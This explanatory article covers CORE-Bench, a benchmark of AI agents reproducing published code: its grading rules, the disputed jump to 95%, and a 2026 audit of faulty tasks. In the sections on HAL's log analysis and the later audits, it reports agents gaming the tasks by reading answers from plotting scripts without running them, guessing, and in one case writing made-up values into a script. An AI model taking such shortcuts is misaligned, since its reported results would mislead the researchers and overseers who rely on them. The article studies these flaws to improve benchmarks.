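# How CORE-Bench was declared solved, and the grading errors found on the way

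## What CORE-Bench tests and how it scores answers

CORE-Bench, short for Computational Reproducibility Agent Benchmark, tests whether AI agents can rerun the code behind published scientific papers and report the results. An agent here is a language model together with its scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands, read files and take many steps in a row. Zachary Siegel, then at Princeton University, was the lead author, with Princeton colleagues Sayash Kapoor, Nitya Nadgir, Benedikt Stroebl and Arvind Narayanan. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results in September 2024, when the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. The team declared the benchmark solved in December 2025, with a score of 95%. In June 2026, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reported faults in most of the original tasks. How far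 to trust these scores depends on how the team built the tasks and graded the answers.

### Why rerunning code is worth testing

Computational reproducibility is the ability to get a study's results again using its original code and data. This takes much less work than replication, which means redoing the experiment, perhaps with new human subjects. But it still often fails, for example because researchers forget to record which versions of software libraries they used, old libraries don't run on new hardware, or code from a Windows machine breaks on Linux.

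Siegel and colleagues collected earlier surveys of papers that came with code and data. One in medicine failed to reproduce 3 of 17 studies, and one in economics replicated fewer than 15 of more than 150. They also reviewed the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which independent researchers try to reproduce papers from leading venues. The researchers fully reproduced only 18 of 28 papers with full code and data, and in six cases they could not fully reproduce the results even after talking to the original authors.

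An agent that could reliably reproduce computational results would be immediately useful. Scientists could check their own repositories before publishing, and journals could check submissions. The joint announcement, *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, estimates that experts spend millions of hours a year on such work, but gives no source. A month earlier, Sakana AI had released an "AI Scientist", which it presented as a system for fully automatic discovery. The announcement calls the evidence for such claims poor. It argues that it makes sense to measure reproduction first, because reproducing old research is easier than doing new research and often a part of it.

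### Ninety papers at three levels

CORE-Bench's tasks had to be realistically hard, but checking whether a single paper reproduces can take a few hours, and the team needed about a hundred papers from unrelated fields. To reduce this work, they used CodeOcean, a site that hosts capsules, which are packaged copies of one paper's code, data and software requirements that are known to run with little effort. They started from all 5,090 capsules on the site and applied ten criteria, which left 90 papers, 37 from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine. Of these, 45 were for developing agents and 45 for testing them.

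To be included, a capsule's code had to finish in under 45 minutes on CodeOcean's hardware and give results that varied little between runs. The benchmark's authors also had to be able to reproduce the capsule locally. They required a README file, clearly labelled output and a fairly simple command to start the code. They acknowledged that many real papers would fail these criteria, but they wanted a high score to be attainable.

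CORE-Bench contains only reproducible papers. The CORE-Bench paper says irreproducible ones were unnecessary because the questions are about what the code outputs, not whether a paper's claims are right. That is reasonable for scoring, but a journal editor would mostly want to know whether an agent can tell an irreproducible paper from its own failure to install something. A high score on CORE-Bench is weak evidence that it can.

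Each capsule gives one task at each of three levels, hence 270 tasks. The 181 questions are the same at every level, and only the help changes:

- On Easy, the agent gets the output of a successful run and just has to find the answers in it.
- On Medium, it gets instructions and a Dockerfile, a recipe from which the program Docker builds a working software environment. The agent runs the command and then looks for the answers.
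- On Hard, it gets the code, the data and the README, with no installation recipe. CORE-Bench Hard has 45 test tasks, and nearly all the later argument is about them.

### One Hard task, step by step

Capsule-8807709 contains code that simulates how things spread through a network. The agent starts in a fresh virtual machine with the capsule's files and a prompt that lists the questions. Siegel and colleagues published a run that used CORE-Agent, their own scaffold for the benchmark, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model.

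The agent read the README and listed the files in the folder. The file that normally lists a Python project's packages was missing, so the agent installed two packages and ran the main script, which failed because a third package, network-diffusion, was absent. The agent installed the then current version, 0.14.4, from the public index, but the script crashed again because it needed a component that only version 0.6 supported. Nothing in the capsule gave that version number, and the agent searched the web for it but did not find it before its budget ran out. The authors remark that a human could easily get stuck at the same place.

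If the script had run, the agent would still have had to work out which output file held each answer, then write a file, report.json, that pairs each question's text with a value. Once an agent signals that it has finished, the harness (the program that runs the benchmark) downloads the report, deletes the virtual machine and grades the answers on a different computer, where the agent cannot tamper with the grading.

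In the same run, the agent looked up the capsule on CodeOcean's website to find the missing requirements, and searched for how to create an account. This failed because the site needs JavaScript, which the agent's browsing tool could not run. The team then blocked the site in the released version of the harness.

### The grading rule

A task has between one and eight questions. Some ask for text, such as the label on a figure's axis, and others for a number, such as a model's test accuracy. The grader, the program that compares the agent's answers with the stored ones, counts the task as solved only if every answer is correct. Each task has at least one question that an agent could not get right by guessing, usually one with an open-ended numerical answer.

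An agent solves a task only if it answers every question correctly. If it had a 90% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, it would solve 81% of two-question tasks but only 43% of eight-question tasks. A single wrong stored answer in the benchmark is therefore enough to fail an agent on the whole task. The original grader also rejected a correct answer if the agent had left the final period off the question's text, so Inspect Evals' *CORE-Bench*, a version of the benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, strips trailing punctuation before grading.

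For numbers, the grader needs some tolerance, since many programs involve randomness. The authors ran each capsule three times by hand and accepted any answer inside the 95% prediction interval of those runs. A prediction interval is the range in which one further run should land 95% of the time. (A confidence interval is a different thing, a range for the long-run average.) If results scatter in a normal distribution, the standard formula is

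mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of runs, s is their standard deviation and t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution that grows as the number of runs shrinks. With three runs t is about 4.30 and the square root about 1.155, so the interval is roughly the mean ± 4.97s.

If a capsule trains a classifier and reports accuracies of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 in three runs, the mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the grader accepts anything from about 0.76 to 0.86. That range is five times as wide as the spread of the runs. The formula sets a wide range because three runs give little information about how much a program's output varies. An agent that copied 0.84 from the wrong row of a table would therefore pass.

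The low-variance criterion was necessary because results that vary widely between runs make the grader's interval too wide. CORE-Bench rejected one capsule because it output a probability of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second. If a third run had landed halfway between, the interval would have gone from about −0.29 to 1.50, and the grader would have accepted any probability.

The interval is meant to allow for answers that vary between runs, but only 17 of the 181 questions have such answers. The other 164 have a single fixed answer.

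### The first scores

Siegel and colleagues tested two scaffolds. The first was AutoGPT, a popular general-purpose agent, which they left almost unmodified. The second was CORE-Agent, a version of AutoGPT that they spent a few days adapting. They added an automatic check that the report file existed and had the right keys, and gave the agent some hints, such as to work out which packages the code needs before running it. They ran each scaffold with GPT-4o and with the smaller, cheaper GPT-4o-mini, and limited spending to $4 per task.

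| Scaffold | Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| CORE-Agent | GPT-4o-mini | 44.4% | 32.6% | 16.3% |
| AutoGPT | GPT-4o | 35.6% | 37.8% | 6.7% |
| AutoGPT | GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

The CORE-Agent figures are averages over three runs, and whether the agent solved a given task often depended on chance. With GPT-4o, CORE-Agent solved 14 of the 45 Hard tasks in at least one run, but only 4 in all three.

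The scaffold also had a large effect. A few days of work on it tripled GPT-4o's score on Hard. The authors guessed that stronger models would need less of this tailoring.

On Hard, agents typically failed because they ran into conflicts between package versions and kept trying to install the same library until they used up their budget, as happened in capsule-8807709. Raising the budget from $4 to $10 on the training papers increased GPT-4o's score only from 26% to 31% and did not improve GPT-4o-mini's. CORE-Agent with GPT-4o spent an average of $0.54 on each task it solved and $2.59 on each task it failed.

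Agents also picked the wrong output file, even on Easy, where they had no code to run. In one case the answer was a p-value in a plot named Figure_A17. The agent opened Figures 2 and 3 instead, found no p-value, and reported "> 0.05". Questions about images were generally harder than questions about text. On Easy, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o answered 59% of image questions correctly and 88% of text questions.

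Although the best score was only 21%, the CORE-Bench paper discussed saturation, where scores get so close to the top that the benchmark no longer separates good agents from better ones. Because the tasks come from public repositories, the team could update them periodically. They hoped this would limit both saturation and contamination, where test material leaks into a model's training data.

### One scaffold for many models

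In 2025 the Princeton group made CORE-Bench Hard part of a larger project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), again with Siegel as a co-author, describes the project. The group wanted to make models easier to compare. If one company tests its model in one scaffold and a rival uses another, a gap between the scores could come from either the model or the scaffold. Before HAL, only two of its nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the chosen models in the same scaffold. The team ran nine models across all nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 agent runs costing about $40,000.

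The HAL team used two scaffolds for CORE-Bench Hard: CORE-Agent and a "generalist" one that they also ran on other benchmarks. This CORE-Agent was a new program that the team had built on smolagents, a Hugging Face library that makes it easy to swap models. The 21% from 2024 and HAL's later scores therefore come from different software with the same name.

HAL's page for the *CORE-Agent* scaffold lists results for 24 models and settings, ranging from 51% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to 7% for DeepSeek R1. Nearly all of these are single runs, and each of the 45 tasks is worth 2.2 percentage points. A model at 44% therefore solved only two more tasks than one at 40%, which wouldn't be a safe basis for ranking them.

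The design relied on the assumption that models and scaffolds are only loosely coupled, so that one scaffold can be used to compare many models. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the team, spelled out this assumption. Some scores on HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard don't fit this assumption well. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high reasoning setting, scored 27% with CORE-Agent and 36% with the generalist scaffold. GPT-5, at its medium setting, also scored 27% with CORE-Agent but only 11% with the generalist scaffold.

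## The score rises from 42% to 95% in December 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the HAL team soon tested it on CORE-Bench Hard. It solved 19 of the 45 tasks (42%) with CORE-Agent, and a larger reasoning budget did not change the score. It scored 33% with the generalist scaffold, according to HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. An older Anthropic model, Opus 4.1, stayed at the top of the leaderboard with 51%.

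The following week Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in a scaffold he had built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He had also found that the grader was rejecting correct answers. The team spent three days checking both findings, and on 3 December 2025 Sayash Kapoor announced the results in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The new agent scored 78% with the original grader and 95% after the team corrected the grading by hand.

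Carlini's employer made both the model and the scaffold, so it matters who checked the result. Kapoor thanked Peter Kirgis, Nitya Nadgir, Kangheng Liu and Arvind Narayanan for the work, and did not mention Siegel, the benchmark's lead author. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard marks the run as verified, meaning the HAL team reproduced it, and offers Carlini's script for download.

### Two scaffolds, four models

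The team compared CORE-Agent with Claude Code on four Anthropic models. The costs are HAL's totals for all 45 tasks, without a discount for caching.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% ($169) | 78% ($87) | +16 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% ($92) | 62% ($68) | +8 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% ($100) | 47% ($66) | +6 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% ($412) | 42% ($332) | −4 |

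Claude Code was cheaper every time. With Opus 4.5 it cost about $2.50 per solved task, against $8.90 with CORE-Agent.

Each score comes from a single run, so some of these differences could be due to chance. In a rough test that treats each model's two runs as independent samples, the Opus 4.5 gap is 3.4 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be luck. The Sonnet 4.5 gap is 1.7 standard errors, and the other two are smaller. Pairing the results task by task would make the test more sensitive. The reversal for Opus 4.1 is especially weak evidence, because HAL had run CORE-Agent at two reasoning settings for each model and the comparison uses the better score. At the other setting, Opus 4.1 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the same as with Claude Code.

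So the jump for Opus 4.5 is the result that needs explaining. Kapoor offered two hypotheses but wrote that the team was unsure of the cause.

One hypothesis was that Anthropic had tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. A company that builds both can train its model on the tools and prompts that its scaffold uses. The two 4.5 models did gain the most, as this hypothesis predicts. But if Opus 4.5 had a general advantage in Claude Code, it should also show up on other tests. It did not in tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Claude Code did no better with Opus 4.5 than METR's default scaffolds, which include ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and acts again.

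The other hypothesis was that CORE-Agent's low-level instructions had helped weaker models but now hindered a stronger one. In the 2024 version of CORE-Agent, for example, Siegel and colleagues told the model to convert HTML files to PDF or PNG before extracting anything, and to print the whole output folder and go through the five most relevant files before looking at any image. These instructions made sense for GPT-4o, which kept opening the wrong figure, but a model that can find the right number in an HTML file unaided wastes steps on them. Kapoor and colleagues say the prompts of HAL's CORE-Agent were also written for CORE-Bench tasks.

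The hypothesis goes further than the 2024 guess that stronger models would need less tailoring, since it implies that tailoring lowers their scores. Opus 4.5 scored 9 points lower with the less specialised generalist scaffold than with CORE-Agent, which is some evidence against the hypothesis. The obvious test would be to run Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent without the detailed instructions, but Kapoor reported no such run.

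The gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code was later measured at 8 points instead of 36. On the corrected 39-task version of the benchmark, Nadgir and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 scored 82% with CORE-Agent and 90% with Claude Code. The two comparisons aren't exactly equivalent because the tasks had changed.

Kapoor wrote that, whatever the cause, HAL's assumption of one scaffold for many models might no longer hold, and that the team was considering looking for scaffolds that suit particular models. Kapoor also asked AI companies to disclose the scaffold behind any score they publish, which most don't do. If companies tune models to their own scaffolds, outside developers who build products on those models will be at a disadvantage, because they can't do the same. METR's result makes this tuning hypothesis less likely.

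### How correct answers failed

The width of the grader's prediction interval is proportional to the standard deviation of the three manual runs. If all three runs give exactly the same number, both are zero, and the grader accepts only that number. Most of the benchmark's questions have a single fixed answer, so this must have been usual for numerical questions.

A zero-width interval is a problem because computers store most decimals only approximately. In many programming languages 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, and a grader that accepts only 0.3 will reject it. The last digits can also change with the processor or the version of a library, and on CORE-Bench Hard the agent has to choose the library versions itself. An agent can therefore run the code correctly and still get a result that differs from the stored answer by a trillionth.

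Rounding causes larger differences. Anthropic's January 2026 guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives an example in which the grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. The original rule was thus very lenient when code gave noisy results and very strict when code always gave the same result.

Two groups later changed the rule. Since an update on 23 December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark, Inspect Evals' *CORE-Bench*, rounds the agent's answer to the precision of the stored one. Nadgir and colleagues widened the interval at both ends by the default tolerance of a standard numerical library, roughly one part in 100,000, and also accept an unrounded answer where the stored one is rounded. These changes help an agent that reports too many digits, but in Anthropic's example the agent gave fewer digits than the stored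 answer, 96.124991. Its answer is off by 0.005 and the tolerance is about 0.001, so it would still fail under either group's published rules, unless Anthropic swapped the agent's answer and the stored one.

Other correct answers failed because the question was ambiguous. Kapoor gave no example, but Nadgir and colleagues later listed several. One question asks for the colour of the line with the highest maximum activation for a certain kind of memory. The paper's code draws two plots that fit this description, with different colours, and the grader had stored only one colour. In some other cases, Opus 4.5 used a valid technique that the benchmark's authors had not thought of and got a slightly different answer.

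The team also removed one task because the paper's code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works, so nobody can reproduce the result. The benchmark's creators had run every capsule themselves before including it, so this task became impossible after they built the benchmark. From then on, even a perfect agent could solve at most 44 of the 45 tasks.

### From 35 of 45 to 42 of 44

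The original grader passed Opus 4.5 with Claude Code on 35 of 45 tasks, or 77.8%. After the corrections, Kapoor reported two remaining failures. In one, the agent could not resolve a conflict between software packages, and in the other, it picked the wrong result. With one task removed, the corrected score was 42 of 44, or 95.5%.

Going from 35 to 42 is a net gain of seven tasks, but Kapoor wrote in the announcement that the team had regraded eight tasks as correct. Adding eight to 35 gives 43 of 44, or 97.7%. Neither the announcement nor the leaderboard explains the difference.

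At least two explanations fit the numbers. The grader may already have passed one of the eight tasks in this run, so confirming it by hand did not raise the count. Or the removed task may have been among the 35 that passed, so the count fell to 34 and then rose by eight to 42. The second explanation would mean that the grader had given the agent credit for reproducing a paper that nobody could reproduce.

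On either reading, the grader marked ten tasks as failed, and eight of those failures were due to errors in the task or the grader. The agent itself failed only two tasks, although the 78% score implied that it had failed more than a fifth of them.

With so few tasks, both scores are imprecise. A Wilson interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed score. For a score p on n tasks, the 95% interval is

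(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This gives about 64% to 87% for 35 of 45, and 85% to 99% for 42 of 44. The simpler textbook formula would put the upper end of the second range above 100%. For CORE-Agent's 19 of 45, it gives 29% to 57%, entirely below the other two ranges. The intervals account only for chance in which tasks the agent solves, not for mistakes in the regrading.

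The 95% score is also corrected for grading errors, while the 42% score is not. The leaderboard shows a manually validated score only for the Claude Code run with Opus 4.5, and the same errors probably lowered CORE-Agent's score too. Even if CORE-Agent had answered all eight regraded tasks correctly and received no credit for any of them, its corrected score would be only 27 of 44, or 61%. Going by the published scores, changing the scaffold added about 36 points and the corrections added about 18.

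### Why nobody noticed earlier

Kapoor argued that grading errors were much harder to see when the best agents solved only about 20% of the hardest tasks. An agent that never manages to install a package has no answer for the grader to misjudge, so a faulty question looks the same as a hard one. The faults only become visible when agents finish the task and give answers that look right to a human but are marked wrong.

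Kapoor concluded that automated grading had worked for up to about 80% of the benchmark, and that people had to check the rest. An agent that failed all nine faulty tasks could solve at most 36 of 45, which is also 80%. It could score higher if it happened to give some answers in the form the grader accepted, but once scores neared 80%, most of the remaining failures were likely caused by faults in the benchmark.

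Anthropic's guide suggests finding such faults sooner by checking tasks that a strong model fails in every one of many attempts, since these are more likely to be broken than too hard. That would have been poor advice for CORE-Bench in 2024, when CORE-Agent with GPT-4o failed 31 of the 45 Hard tasks in all three of its runs, though most of those 31 were solvable. By late 2025, it would have produced a short list of tasks to check by hand.

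Kapoor pointed out that other benchmarks had needed similar repairs. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software, had unit tests that passed or failed unpredictably. TauBench, a test of customer-service agents, had counted empty responses as successes, which inflated scores. Scores from before and after such repairs are not comparable. For benchmarks that depend on the live internet, scores are hard to compare over time even without repairs. Kapoor gave the example of websites that add CAPTCHAs, which make the same task harder than it was a year before.

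### What "solved" covered

Kapoor cautioned that real attempts at reproduction could be harder, because the benchmark has a 45-minute limit on running time and asks for a few selected results instead of everything in a paper.

While developing CORE-Bench, the team also built a private test set from other papers, to open once an agent passed 80%. The papers are public, but the team had not disclosed which ones it chose. This guards against developers tuning their agents to the known tasks, though a model could still have seen the papers in training. Opus 4.5 scored 78% with the original grader and passed 80% only after the manual corrections. Kapoor said that the team would now open the private set and share details of the individual bugs and fixes, and that it also planned to test agents on real-world papers at a large scale. Kapoor and colleagues have since stopped adding new models to HAL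 and moved on to measuring how reliable agents are.

Anthropic's guide gives a much shorter account, in which Opus 4.5 scored 42% until an Anthropic researcher found several problems with the benchmark, and then 95% after "fixing bugs and using a less constrained scaffold". It omits the intermediate score of 78%. The change of scaffold accounted for about two thirds of the rise, but a reader of the guide would probably conclude that bad grading explained most of it. The phrase "less constrained" also implies that CORE-Agent did badly because it constrained the model, whereas the Princeton team had left the cause open.

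Anthropic also blamed stochastic tasks, whose results vary from run to run and can't be reproduced exactly. Kapoor did not mention these, and described the interval problem as a problem with fully deterministic results. Both accounts can be right, because three matching runs don't prove that a program always gives the same answer. If a program gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, three runs will agree about half the time. The benchmark would then list that answer as the only correct one, and the grader would fail an agent that got the other answer. Nadgir and colleagues later found a task in which the three original runs agreed but further runs did not.

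The review Kapoor described covered answers the grader had marked wrong. Rechecking only those can raise a score but not lower it. Kapoor reported no similar check of the answers marked right, some of which an agent might have reached without running the paper's code.

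## A second review in June 2026 finds faults in 31 of 45 tasks

In June 2026 Nadgir and colleagues published a more thorough review of CORE-Bench Hard. They examined both the answers the grader had marked right and those it had marked wrong, and found faults in 31 of the 45 tasks. The December check had dealt with nine. Four of the benchmark's five creators took part in the new review, so the team was largely checking its own work. The corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks.

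### How the team sorted the tasks

The team worked from logs, the full records of what each agent did. These can be long (Opus 4.5 took 262 messages on one task), so a language model did the first reading. It worked through Docent, a tool that compares logs with a written rubric and flags the steps that match. The rubric covered three things:

- Where the grader had marked an answer wrong, whether the agent had in fact done the task from start to finish and given a defensible answer.
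- Where the grader had marked an answer right, whether the agent had failed to reproduce the paper properly or got the final computation wrong.
- In every case, whether the agent could read the answer from a file that already existed, or get it from one by a trivial step such as counting rows.

People then read the logs of every failed task and every task the model had flagged. They judged whether the agent had reproduced the paper's code properly, and whether its final computation (the step from the code's output to the answer) was right. They compared these two judgements with the grader's mark to decide what to do with each task.

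| Grader's mark | Code reproduced properly? | Final computation right? | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | Yes | The agent solved the task as intended | Keep |
| Right | Yes | No | The agent ran the code but took the answer from an older file | Remove |
| Right | No | Yes | The agent ran only the part it needed, or wrote its own script | Keep |
| Right | No | No | The agent guessed or copied the answer | Remove |
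| Wrong | Yes | Yes | The question, ground truth or grader has an error | Edit |
| Wrong | At least one "no" | | The agent made a mistake | Keep |
| Wrong | Nobody can do the task | | Data or software is missing | Remove |

The third row is a judgement call. A reproducibility check is meant to test whether a paper's code works, and an agent that writes its own script may get the right number without testing that. Kapoor and colleagues listed something similar as a shortcut in HAL's 2025 log analysis. When GPT-5 could not run a paper's code, it computed the values directly from the data by a different method. Under the 2026 rules, the team could keep such a task if the computation was correct and not trivial.

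### Fifteen tasks with errors, twenty with shortcuts

The team found errors in 15 tasks:

- One had the wrong ground truth. The question asked for the highest value on a y-axis, and the stored answer was the lowest.
- Three had unclear or faulty questions. One asked for the best accuracy on a test dataset without making clear which dataset it meant.
- Seven had grading errors. In one, the same accuracy appeared unrounded in a text file and rounded in a figure, and the grader accepted only the figure's version.
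- Four were unsolvable, because data or software was no longer available or because the results changed from run to run.

In 20 tasks, an agent could take a shortcut and get the answer trivially from a file that already existed. Four of these were among the 15 tasks with errors, so 15 + 20 − 4 = 31 tasks had faults, leaving 14 of the original 45 with no known fault.

The team removed 16 tasks and edited 15. According to the table, tasks with a shortcut should be removed, but 20 tasks had one and the team removed only 16, so at least four stayed in edited form. They could stay because many tasks have several questions, and the team sometimes dropped or rewrote only the affected one. Dropping a question makes a task a little easier, since an agent has to answer all of them correctly.

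To replace some of the lost tasks, Nadgir and colleagues put 27 candidates written for a competition called AgentBeats through the same review and added ten of them. Together with the 29 surviving tasks, these make 39. Medicine rose from 13 of 45 tasks to 16 of 39, while computer science fell from 18 to 13.

### What the faults looked like

Nadgir and colleagues describe five faulty tasks in detail. Their list mixes CORE-Bench tasks with tasks from an early draft of CORE-Bench OOD, a companion set that covers other fields, so some of the five may come from that draft.

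In capsule-9670283, the agent has to give the labels of the blue and orange lines in a plot. The Python library Matplotlib draws the first line in blue and the second in orange by default, so an agent can match the labels to the colors by reading the plotting script, without drawing the plot.

A separate audit found an agent doing this. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used language models to scan logs from several benchmarks, including the Easy and Medium levels of CORE-Bench. On the Medium version of this task, GPT-5.4 was told to run three scripts, which encode images, train a model and plot the result. It opened the third script, read the labels "top_1 distances" and "top_2 distances", and answered without running any of the scripts. The answers to both of the task's questions are labels, so the task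 has none of the open-ended numerical questions that Siegel and colleagues usually relied on to rule out guessing.

Capsule-3262218 comes from a study of how researchers respond when a replication contradicts their work. One question is how many counter-arguments about methods the researchers offered. A data file already has a column for this, so the agent's correct answer shows only that it can count the rows marked TRUE.

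The answer in capsule-4299879 is a p-value from a bootstrap, a method that draws many random samples from the data. The script sets a seed at the start, which makes the draws the same every time. An agent that runs only the bootstrap part skips that line and gets different samples. The keep rule allows partial runs, but here a sensible one could produce an answer that the grader rejects.

Capsule-2675546 asks for a value from a curve, and the value depends on the software versions used. The benchmark's creators used Python 3.6, and an agent that used Python 3.12 with newer libraries got a different answer. Without an installation recipe, an agent may be unable to tell which version produced the grader's answer. Someone checking the paper would benefit from learning that the number depends on the version, but the grader would mark the agent wrong.

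Capsule-5801588 is the task whose three original runs agreed by luck. The grader kept marking agents wrong although their logs showed no mistake, so the team ran the script twice more and found that the answer varied. If one answer comes up 70% of the time and another 30%, the chance that three runs agree is

0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.343 + 0.027 = 0.37

Five runs would still all agree 17% of the time, and it takes nine to get that chance below 5%. Nine runs per capsule would have tripled the manual work of building the benchmark. The audit used the agents' failed attempts as extra runs, which required no more manual work.

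### Changes to the grader

Besides widening the numerical tolerance and allowing unrounded answers, Nadgir and colleagues made two smaller changes. The grader now treats the logical value True and the text "True" as the same answer, which mattered for one task. It also accepts more than one answer to some questions in five of the v1.1 capsules.

The new tolerance was too small for one of those capsules, which prints a score unrounded in a plot's title and rounded to three decimals in the legend. Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model, computed 0.4929241 in three scaffolds and reported 0.493 each time. The two values differ by about 0.00008, but the tolerance for a score of this size is about 0.000005. The team therefore had to list both values as correct by hand, and a similar answer in another task would still be marked wrong until someone noticed it.

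Another question asks for the p-value of a comparison between two groups, but the capsule's output contains three p-values that fit. The grader now accepts any of them. This is fair to the agent because the question is ambiguous, but it also makes the question easier.

### Could the team have found the faults sooner?

In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Kapoor argues that weak agents fail too early to reveal grading errors. Nadgir and colleagues say the same is true of shortcuts, and conclude that nobody could have anticipated all the faults before scores neared the maximum.

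For shortcuts, this is hard to square with HAL's own log analysis from October 2025, when the best score on CORE-Bench Hard was still about 50%. Kapoor and colleagues had run the same tool, Docent, on logs from CORE-Agent and published five examples:

- o4-mini searched the code for an axis label instead of running it.
- o4-mini guessed which of two scheduling programs used more energy and which had the shorter waiting time, from how such programs typically behave.
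- GPT-5 computed values directly from the data, as described above.
- o4-mini failed to run an R script and then searched the code for the figures.
- DeepSeek V3 ran into errors and wrote made-up values into the script.

GPT-5 and o4-mini (at its high reasoning setting) solved only 27% of the tasks with CORE-Agent. In at least three of the five examples, the agent took the shortcut because it could not run the code, so getting stuck early seems to have encouraged shortcuts. Siegel and colleagues documented that CORE-Agent's original prompt for the Easy level even told the agent to make its "best guess" when unsure.

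In the same analysis, Docent flagged an impassable problem with the environment, such as a dependency error, in 40% of failed CORE-Bench runs and 11% of successful ones. If a run succeeded despite this flag, either the flag was wrong or the agent found the answer some other way, so those runs would have been a good place to look for shortcuts. Since 60% of the failed runs had no such flag, many agents were probably getting past installation by 2025.

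HAL's findings fell far short of an audit. Kapoor and colleagues gave examples of shortcuts on CORE-Bench, but did not say how many there were or whether the grader had accepted the answers. They checked only one of their CORE-Bench rubrics by hand, the one for agents that verify their own results. All 31 flags they checked were right, but they did not check how many cases the flagging model had missed, which takes much more work when the logs are long.

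The team could have found some types of fault earlier than others. A second person comparing the questions with the figures could have found the reversed y-axis answer in 2024, and probably the unclear questions too. Searching each capsule's files for the stored answers would have exposed some shortcuts. Rounding problems and unstable results only become visible after many runs, and nobody could have found the dead download link before it stopped working. So the claim holds up well for most grading errors but poorly for shortcuts.

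### What the audit may have missed

Nadgir and colleagues warn that log analysis is not exhaustive. Someone has to specify in advance what to look for, some faults appear only in particular runs, and people have to check the language model's flags. They plan to keep updating v1.1 as they find more faults.

Mohl and colleagues measured how much such scanning misses, using a different tool and logs from several benchmarks. One of their scanners looked for cases where the agent had access to the answer. It caught 70% of the cases that human reviewers confirmed when it used GPT-5.4, but only 42% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a flag from either model counted, the scanner caught 75%, but it also flagged 20% of the logs in which reviewers saw no clear violation. Some false alarms occurred because the scanners lacked context, such as the fact that CORE-Bench leaves Python packages uninstalled on purpose.

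In the June audit, people read the logs of all failed runs, but read the log of a successful run only if the language model had flagged it. So a shortcut that the model missed would go unnoticed unless it showed up in another agent's log for the same task. The count of 20 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### Correcting scores in both directions

A grader can fail an agent that solved a task, or pass one that didn't. The number of tasks it reports as solved is therefore

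reported = really solved − wrongly failed + wrongly passed

The December check corrected wrongful failures but not passes earned through shortcuts, so it could only raise the score. Correcting only one kind of error can make the score less accurate, because the two kinds partly cancel out. Suppose the grader passes an agent on 35 of 45 tasks, five of them because of shortcuts, and wrongly fails it on eight others. The agent really solved 38, so the original score is three too low. Correcting only the failures gives 43, which is five too high.

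The shortcuts found in the June audit can't explain most of the 95% score. After the December corrections, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code had passed all but three of the original 45 tasks. At least 17 of those passes were on tasks with a known shortcut, though this doesn't mean that the agent used it. The agent also passed at least 22 of the 25 tasks without a known shortcut, or 88%.

The closest result to a score corrected in both directions is 89.7% (35 of 39 tasks), which Nadgir and colleagues report for the same model and scaffold on v1.1. Its 95% interval is 76% to 96%. The December interval was 85% to 99%, so chance alone could explain the drop.

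The two scores also come from different tests. The new version keeps only 29 of the original tasks, some with changed questions, and adds ten. Removing tasks with shortcuts probably lowers the score, while removing unsolvable tasks and loosening the grader raises it. A cleaner comparison would use only questions that are identical in both versions.

The time limit matters too. Claude Code had 45 minutes per task on v1.1, and Kapoor's announcement gives no limit for the December run. Five of Claude Code's seven failures on v1.1, counting both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, were timeouts. In one, Opus 4.5 had derived the correct answer but ran out of time before finishing the task. The original selection rule allowed papers whose code takes up to 45 minutes to run, so an agent has almost no time to install the software for a paper near that limit.

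## Whether to retire a benchmark once scores near 100%

When the best agents all score close to 100% on a benchmark, researchers usually stop using it and build a harder one. Nadgir and colleagues call this "retire-and-replace", and their June 2026 paper is mainly an argument against it. Their examples of the practice include ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning puzzles now in its third version, and the move from SWE-bench to the harder SWE-bench Pro.

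Nadgir and colleagues argue that a benchmark can still be useful after accuracy saturation, the state in which the best agents' scores are too close together to tell apart statistically. In their view, it can still help someone deciding whether to use an agent find out what the agent costs, whether it gives the same answer twice, whether it works in other fields and whether it saves people time. They accept that replacing the benchmark may suit companies that want to show their new model beats a rival's, since that takes a test on which the two score differently.

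One objection to keeping the old benchmark is that researchers could measure cost or consistency just as well on a harder one. HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists costs for dozens of agents that scored far below 100%, and Nadgir and colleagues say that accuracy alone was never enough. To justify keeping the old benchmark, they need to show that it serves some of these purposes better than a new one would, or that new benchmarks bring problems of their own, and there is some evidence for both.

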